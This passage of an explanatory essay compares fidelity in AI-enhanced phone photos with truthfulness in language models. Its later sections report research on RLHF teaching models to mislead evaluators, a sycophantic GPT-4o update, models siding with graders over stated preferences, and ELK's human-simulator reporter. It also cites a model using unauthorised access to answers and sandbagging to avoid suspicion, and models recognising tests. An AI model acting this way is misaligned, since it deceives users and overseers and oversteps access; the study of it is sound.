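Blur can mislead too, because a smooth patch might be plaster that the camera couldn't resolve or plaster that really is smooth. A visible mark, such as hatching, would remove the ambiguity but make the picture uglier. The rule also depends entirely on the estimated chance of error. A network that has thoroughly learned what the moon looks like would estimate that the craters it adds are almost certainly right, so it would draw them on the grey square.

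### Tests that change the scene

Whichever objective they choose, engineers can specify that the camera must pass the practical test described at the start, which is to change the scene and check whether the picture changes too.

| Change to the scene | Effect on the raw image | Result the specification should require |
|---|---|---|
| add or remove a detail | clearly visible | the detail appears or disappears in the picture |
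| add or remove a detail | too small to detect | no sharp version of the detail in either picture |
| change only the colour of the light | clearly visible | objects keep their colours, if the aim is to show objects |
| change only the colour of the light | clearly visible | the picture changes colour, if the aim is to show the light |

The last two rows require opposite things, so one picture can't satisfy both. Neutral white balance passes the third and fails the fourth by design.

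To test enhancement, a tester could photograph a printed moon with one large crater painted out, a street sign with a misspelt word, or a plain window like the one in Delhi to which a Pixel added a pattern. Removing a detail is usually more revealing than adding one, because a removed detail that still appears in the picture can only have come from the prior, whereas a detail present in the scene could also have come from the lens.

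Iagaru and colleagues devised a version for doctors and analysts who can't alter the scene. The user picks a detail from another image, such as a cyst, and the software removes whatever part of it the sensor would have detected, then blends the remainder into the restored picture. If the result still looks like a cyst, the measurement can't reveal whether the patient has one, so its absence from the restored picture isn't reliable. If only a faint smear remains, the sensor would have detected a real cyst there, so its absence can be trusted. The procedure works in reverse for removing a detail, and it needs no true image.

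The researchers tried this on brain scans made with an eighth of the usual measurements. They could add a cyst, and add or remove blood vessels, without any of it showing in the network's output. A larger mass was harder to hide because much of it registered in the measurement. In satellite images sharpened fourfold, the data weren't enough to determine whether some buildings were in good or bad condition. But when the researchers tried to erase a group of houses, blurred shapes remained, so any restorer consistent with the data would have to show something there.

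The method requires an exact and fairly simple description of the camera, and it checks only the details that someone thinks to try. Kc and colleagues object similarly to medical tests built around one task, such as finding a small lesion, because the false details that learned systems produce vary and are often unpredictable. Iagaru and colleagues searched automatically for pairs of different scenes with nearly the same measurement. The search worked on small satellite patches but found no usable pairs among more than 16,500 brain images, because whole scans are too varied for two to match by chance.

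Testers should therefore choose scenes according to how much harm an error would do, and publish results for each kind of scene instead of one average. They can reuse scenes from known failures involving smoke, red dust, eclipses, purple LEDs and small print, as long as the engineers don't train on the same pictures. Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. If a camera passes 300 independent tests on one kind of scene without an error, its failure rate on that kind is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). After only ten passes, the rate could still be as high as about one in four.

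### Keeping a record as well as a pleasing picture

A camera can save a record that stays close to what the sensor measured and make a separate version for viewing. Engineers can then make the viewing version pleasing without destroying information.

Raw files are the oldest form of this. A raw image of the orange sky keeps the orange even if the phone's processed picture does not, and a raw image of a blurred moon stays blurred. An AppleInsider article hostile to Google's zoom describes Apple's ProRAW format as "still tied to what the sensor saw". However, raw files are large, and someone has to turn them into pictures before anyone can use them. They also record the light that reached the sensor, which can differ from what a person saw.

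Google's zoom saves the unenhanced photograph beside the enhanced one, which is a more convenient record. An Android Authority writer compared the two versions of a picture of a hotel in Phoenix and found that a stain on the wall had the same shape and colour in both, so the model had not added it. The unenhanced copy, which Android Authority calls "unprocessed", is still a finished picture with its own white balance and noise reduction. Comparing the copies can reveal craters that the model added, but if the phone had turned an orange sky grey, both copies would probably be grey.

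Saving both a plain and an enhanced file also protects people only if the two are shared together. Among the Pixel owners who posted pictures of the lunar eclipse in August 2026, Droid Life found at least one who had shared both versions, which made the difference obvious. When owners posted only the enhanced version, viewers had nothing to compare it with.

Another option is to capture more detail instead of generating it. Photosynthesis, an iPhone app announced for summer 2026, takes pictures with two lenses at once and merges them, so the telephoto lens supplies real detail for the middle of a wide shot. Brackets on the screen show which area will benefit. The maker's promise that the camera captures "every pixel" overlooks demosaicing, but the extra detail does come from extra light. The app can't show anything that neither lens resolved, so it offers no equivalent of a 100x zoom.

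### What a signed history can and can't show

Once a picture leaves the phone, viewers need a way to find out how it was made. Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to the file. Each credential must list the actions that the signer says took place, such as creating or editing the picture, and include a cryptographic link to the file, so that any later change to the picture breaks the match (C2PA, 2025). The history can point to earlier files, which the standard calls ingredients.

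In an example from the C2PA standard's guidance, a newspaper editor opens a photojournalist's picture, crops it and darkens the corners. The new credential lists both edits, and the standard requires it to identify the original photograph as the parent. If the newspaper has kept the original, an editor can compare the two versions.

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every JPEG their camera app takes, including those made without AI. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, give a good reason for this: if companies label only AI pictures, people tend to assume that any unlabelled picture is free of AI. Google therefore wants viewers to distinguish pictures with a verifiable history from those without one. To protect privacy, the phone uses each signing key for only one photograph, so nobody can link two pictures through their signatures.

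A C2PA credential establishes that a file's recorded history is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA states that credentials make no judgement about whether that history is "true". The history may also have gaps, because some software changes a file without updating the record. A photograph showing craters on the sun could carry a valid credential, since a real phone took it at the stated time and processed it in the stated way. So could a photograph that shows an orange sky as grey, and its credential would probably not mention AI, because white balance is an ordinary part of taking a picture.

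Labels are also coarse. An owner can learn that AI processed a zoom picture, but not that the lens recorded the sign and the software invented the pattern on the window. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, includes a section on regions of interest, and the code documented in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4* uses such regions in its records of edits. A phone could therefore record which area it had altered. With generative zoom, that area may be nearly the whole frame, so it would be more useful to store a map of where the detail lacks support, like the masks that Adame and colleagues produce. Somebody would still have to calibrate the map on the right kinds of scene and show it to viewers who never open the file's details.

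### The candidates on three hard pictures

The table shows the result of each approach for the orange sky of September 2020, the blurred moon on a monitor, and the smudged digit. The moon results assume software trained only on images of the real moon.

| Approach | Orange sky | Blurred moon | Smudged digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least distortion | grey with a neutral target, orange with a daylight one | may draw sharp craters, because all its training moons have them | a 3 with pale grey strokes on the left |
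| Consistency with the measurement | grey and orange both pass | craters pass if they average out to the recorded blur | a 3 and an 8 both pass |
| Preference, with the blurry input or raw image in view | depends on whether raters want the light or the objects | raters may accept the craters | raters can't tell which digit is right |
| Preference, with the true scene in view | raters would probably keep much of the orange | raters can reject the craters | raters can reject a wrong digit |
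| Calibrated uncertainty | no warning unless the calibration scenes include smoke | may mark false craters as trustworthy | marks the left side as doubtful |
| Leaving blur | no help, because the sensor recorded the colour | draws craters if the estimated chance of error is low | leaves the left side unclear, so a clerk checks it |
| Changing the scene | grey fails if the picture should show the light | fails if a painted-out crater returns | any crisp digit fails if a 3 and an 8 give the same measurement |
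| Separate record | a raw file keeps the orange, but an unenhanced JPEG may not | either kind of file keeps the blur | either kind of file keeps the smudge |
| Content credentials | show that a camera took the picture | can show that AI processed it, but not which craters it added | can show that AI processed it, but not which strokes it added |

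## AI systems that report in words

A scorer that receives only a restored picture can't tell a correct digit from a convincing wrong one. People who rate a language model's answers are often in the same position. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract usually wants to avoid reading it, so they may rate a summary that invents a clause as highly as one that describes a real clause.

The ratings matter because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the original model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and its score from the reward model. Training raises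 the score, but it makes answers more correct only where the answers people approve of are also the correct ones.

"Faithful" is also ambiguous when applied to words. A summary can be faithful to a document, even a wrong one; an answer can be faithful to the world; and a report can be faithful to the information inside the system that produced it. Most of the evidence below is about answers that should match the world.

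### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

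The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of the same kind of task, and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

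The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
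|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs usually failed the evaluator's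 first test. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

People could see the damage when image restorers trained on CLIP-IQA made photographs look like paintings. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reward imitated human judgment and had the same weaknesses, so an answer that exploited the reward could also fool people. As a control, they rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

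The study covers two tasks and old models, and an expert with an afternoon to check the answers would have caught more errors. But most chatbot answers get less than three minutes of attention.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 the same weakness affected ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, especially through "overly flattering or agreeable" responses. Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

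The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the changes arrived together, it is unclear from this assessment how much of the problem came from the buttons, but they plausibly contributed. A thumbs-down on code that won't run is good evidence about the code, but a user may like bad marriage advice for months.

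OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied heavily on users' approval. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. An engineer would make a similar mistake by choosing a restorer for its no-reference scores and ignoring a colleague who thought the shapes looked twisted.

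OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials went well. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it still measures satisfaction, and people can stay satisfied with a false belief for a long time.

Newer figures suggest that sycophancy is now less common but depends heavily on the subject. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. People may have strong hopes about these subjects, and the model usually has only the user's account to go on. The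 classifier's criteria included willingness to disagree and praise in proportion to merit. It therefore measured Claude's manner, and a model could pass by politely disagreeing with a user who was right.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers also train models with automatic graders, such as software that runs a program's tests. A model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. No one can tell which from the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

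In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If both copies write code in the style their documents said the grader rewards, the researchers call the model *reward-seeking*, meaning that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether or not it wants anything.

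The first test of the method used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

The main experiment used two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

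| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly sided with the grader against the leadership in both conditions. Its 87% was close to its rate before it was trained on any of the documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. Anyone who watched only that copy would have concluded that it was honest, but its honesty depended on a belief about the grader. Across 14 sets of programming tasks on neutral matters of style, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

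These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The tests also covered only programming, but they show that reinforcement learning aimed at capability can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people the grader is supposed to represent.

### Answers based on expectation

A system can also give false reports without having been rewarded for pleasing anyone. The Xerox scanners did so because they followed a rule that replaced doubtful digits with typical ones. A language model's training gives it far more information about what is typical than any scanner has, so it could make similar substitutions in its reports.

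Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with slightly altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. A system that relies on the picture should detect the change, while one that relies on its prior should not. The grey square on the Samsung moon works as a test in the same way.

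Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the number that would normally be right. Accuracy was 2% for the animals with an extra leg. Telling the models to rely only on the image hardly helped. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the extra leg had been lost before the models began to answer. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a *vision encoder*, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, and it counted the legs with 95% accuracy. If the same is true of the models that failed, they were more like the phones that recorded an orange sky and then removed the orange than like a zoom whose lens never caught the detail. But outside researchers usually can't read the internal values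 of commercial models, so the result may not apply to all five.

*CounterCount* (2026) objects that some of the pictures were hard to read for ordinary reasons, such as high counts, so it is difficult to attribute every failure to expectation. One of Vo's experiments partly answers this. Removing the background, which contains many of the clues to what the object is, raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of expected answers, although the change may also have made the objects easier to see.

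Scores have since risen a great deal. The 2026 figures in the table come from *Seed2.0*, a page where the Chinese company ByteDance Seed promotes its own models, so the company had an interest in the comparison.

| Model | Score on the altered pictures | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues |
| o4-mini, the best of the five in 2025 | 20.3% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed |
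| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed |

If ByteDance scored the same questions in the same way, Google's models went from answering about one in six correctly to almost three in four within roughly a year. The test has been public since May 2025, so some of the improvement could come from developers training on similar pictures, such as chickens with three legs.

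Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested models on new pictures, including brain scans in which the tumour came from a different type of MRI image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions. This was a stress test, because the questions mentioned the usual fact before asking about the picture. Enlarged crops of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect or made things worse for several open models, so better access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

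Newer models still make mistakes of this general kind. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) includes a picture of someone whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered in all three attempts that the person was looking at the viewer. This example doesn't establish how common such errors are or whether expectation caused this one, but people facing a camera usually look at it, so the answer would be right for most portraits.

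### The vault, the camera and the reporter

All these researchers could identify false reports because they knew the right answers. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked what to do when the people in charge don't know the answers. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses a camera that shows a faked scene as its main example.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system picks actions that lead to a good-looking video. Some actions could leave the vault empty and a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the trick. The system would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the video wouldn't show it.

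One remedy is to train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal values and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers for scenes they understand. But a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer, would do as well in training as a *direct translator*, which turns the predictor's information into an answer.

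| Scene | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | a diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Diamond stolen openly | an empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Diamond stolen behind a picture | a diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If the training scenes all resemble the first two rows, both reporters score 100%. If some resemble the third, the direct translator may score lower than the human simulator. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training scenes fooled the people who labelled them. The direct translator would disagree with those 50 labels and score 99.5%, while the human simulator would score 100%.

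*Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the human simulator translates the observations correctly, then fills in everything else by reasoning as a person would. This closely resembles a restorer that matches the measurement and gets the remaining detail from a prior, except that the human simulator uses the viewer's prior.

One response is to give people better evidence, for instance with more sensors or help from other AI systems. ARC considered a series of such improvements by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for a case that defeats it. With better evidence, fewer tricks work. But a reporter can learn to simulate the better-informed people too, and will then be wrong about whatever still fools them. According to ARC, the core difficulty is mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's, because the predictor's representation of the vault may have no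 part that corresponds neatly to "the diamond".

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary, because a human simulator might always give the most likely answer about something off camera, while a direct translator's answers would change with the facts. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal values as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a human would consider consistent with the video. This is posterior sampling, the method that restored smudged digits as 3s and 8s in realistic proportions without identifying which was which. The reporter's answers vary as much as true ones would, but they can still be wrong about the vault in question.

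A more optimistic reply is that ARC asks for too much. It wants a method that works even in the worst case, and training might in practice produce direct translators if they happen to be simpler. The evidence from existing models is mixed. The researchers in Vo's experiment easily extracted the leg count, but they had correct labels to train their classifier on. Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique to detect wrong programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own small model. The technique may have missed information in the small model that its programs were wrong, or the model may have contained no such information.

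ARC held a competition for methods of recovering information that an AI system has and people don't. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals and awarded $70,000 to eight people, but it found counterexamples to the main approaches. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's page for a follow-up project, describes the problem as still lacking a sure method.

### Where the comparison with cameras fails

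Engineers can describe in equations how a camera turns light into a raw image. They can therefore check a restored picture by blurring and shrinking it as the camera would and comparing the result with the raw image. A report in words cannot be checked this way, because no equation turns a meeting into the sentence "the meeting went badly", and many different sentences about the same meeting could be true.

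It is also hard to find an equivalent of the grey card for text. A photographer can put a grey card in almost any scene, and its colour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The nearest equivalents for text are questions with established answers. In the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people worked without time limits and their pooled judgements determined each correct answer, so even the reference was a human judgement. Reports on a model's own work are easier to check. If a coding model reports that all the tests passed, a person can check this against a log, as long as the model doesn't keep the log itself.

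The comparison between cameras and language models is most misleading about the viewer. A manufacturer tunes a phone to the average customer, and the phone cannot adjust a photo of a sunset to the beliefs of the person who will look at it. But a language model receives the user's question, often with strong hints about the answer the user hopes for, and may also draw on details stored from earlier conversations.

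An AI system may also have information about its grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which a late version of o3 disregarded a user's request for an odd number after other text revealed that the grader would reward an even one. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cameras do not degrade their pictures to avoid suspicion. Researchers chose these examples of AI behaviour because they were striking, so the examples don't indicate how often it happens.

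Language models are harder to test than phone cameras because they may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a phone processes a printed moon with a missing crater like any other picture. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and sided with the user. Partly for this reason, they changed beliefs through training instead. While a camera tester changes the scene and checks that the picture changes, they kept the task the same, changed the supposed judge, and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

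Words have a large advantage over images because a report can leave gaps, give sources and mark claims as uncertain, while a camera has to put some colour in every pixel.

### Citations, confidence and abstention

Most of the fidelity objectives for images have some counterpart in text.

| For images | For text | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the measurement | citations that a reader can check | the passage may be genuine but misleading |
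| Preference with the true scene in view | ratings by people who have the right answer | expensive, and impossible if nobody has it |
| Calibrated uncertainty | stated confidence | requires many similar questions with known answers |
| Leaving blur | declining to answer | raters may prefer a confident guess |
| Changing the scene | altering one fact in the source | the model may recognise the test |
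| Separate record | keeping the source or log with the report | somebody has to read it |

Citations are the closest match to consistency, and they have the same weakness. Wen's question-answering model sometimes supported a wrong answer with real quotes from the passage, which caused problems even for evaluators who looked them up. Conversely, *HumanSightBench* includes a case in which a correct answer cited the wrong part of the picture. Testers therefore have to check the answer and the evidence separately.

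*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models in November on questions that people find easy. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. When Anthropic's models failed, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's.

Expressions of doubt help a reader only if they appear in a larger share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 10 wrong, and expresses doubt about 4 of those 10. If it also expresses doubt about 4 of its 90 correct answers, half of its doubtful answers are wrong, so they are worth checking. If it expresses doubt about 36 of the 90, only a tenth of its doubtful answers are wrong, the same as for its answers overall, so the doubt doesn't help a reader find the errors.

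Models rarely decline to answer. In the same test, only 4% of the wrong responses avoided giving a definite answer. Ordinary scoring encourages guessing because it gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than no answer. If each wrong answer lost nine marks, answering would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 90%, the same threshold as for the clerk with the smudged digits.

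The penalty depends on a grader who can recognise wrong answers. In Wen's first experiment, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after RLHF. If such evaluators gave one mark for each answer they accepted and deducted nine for each one they rejected, a wrong answer would lose an average of 2.5 marks instead of 9. Even if they never rejected a correct answer, a model trained on their marks would gain by answering whenever it had more than a 71% chance of being right.
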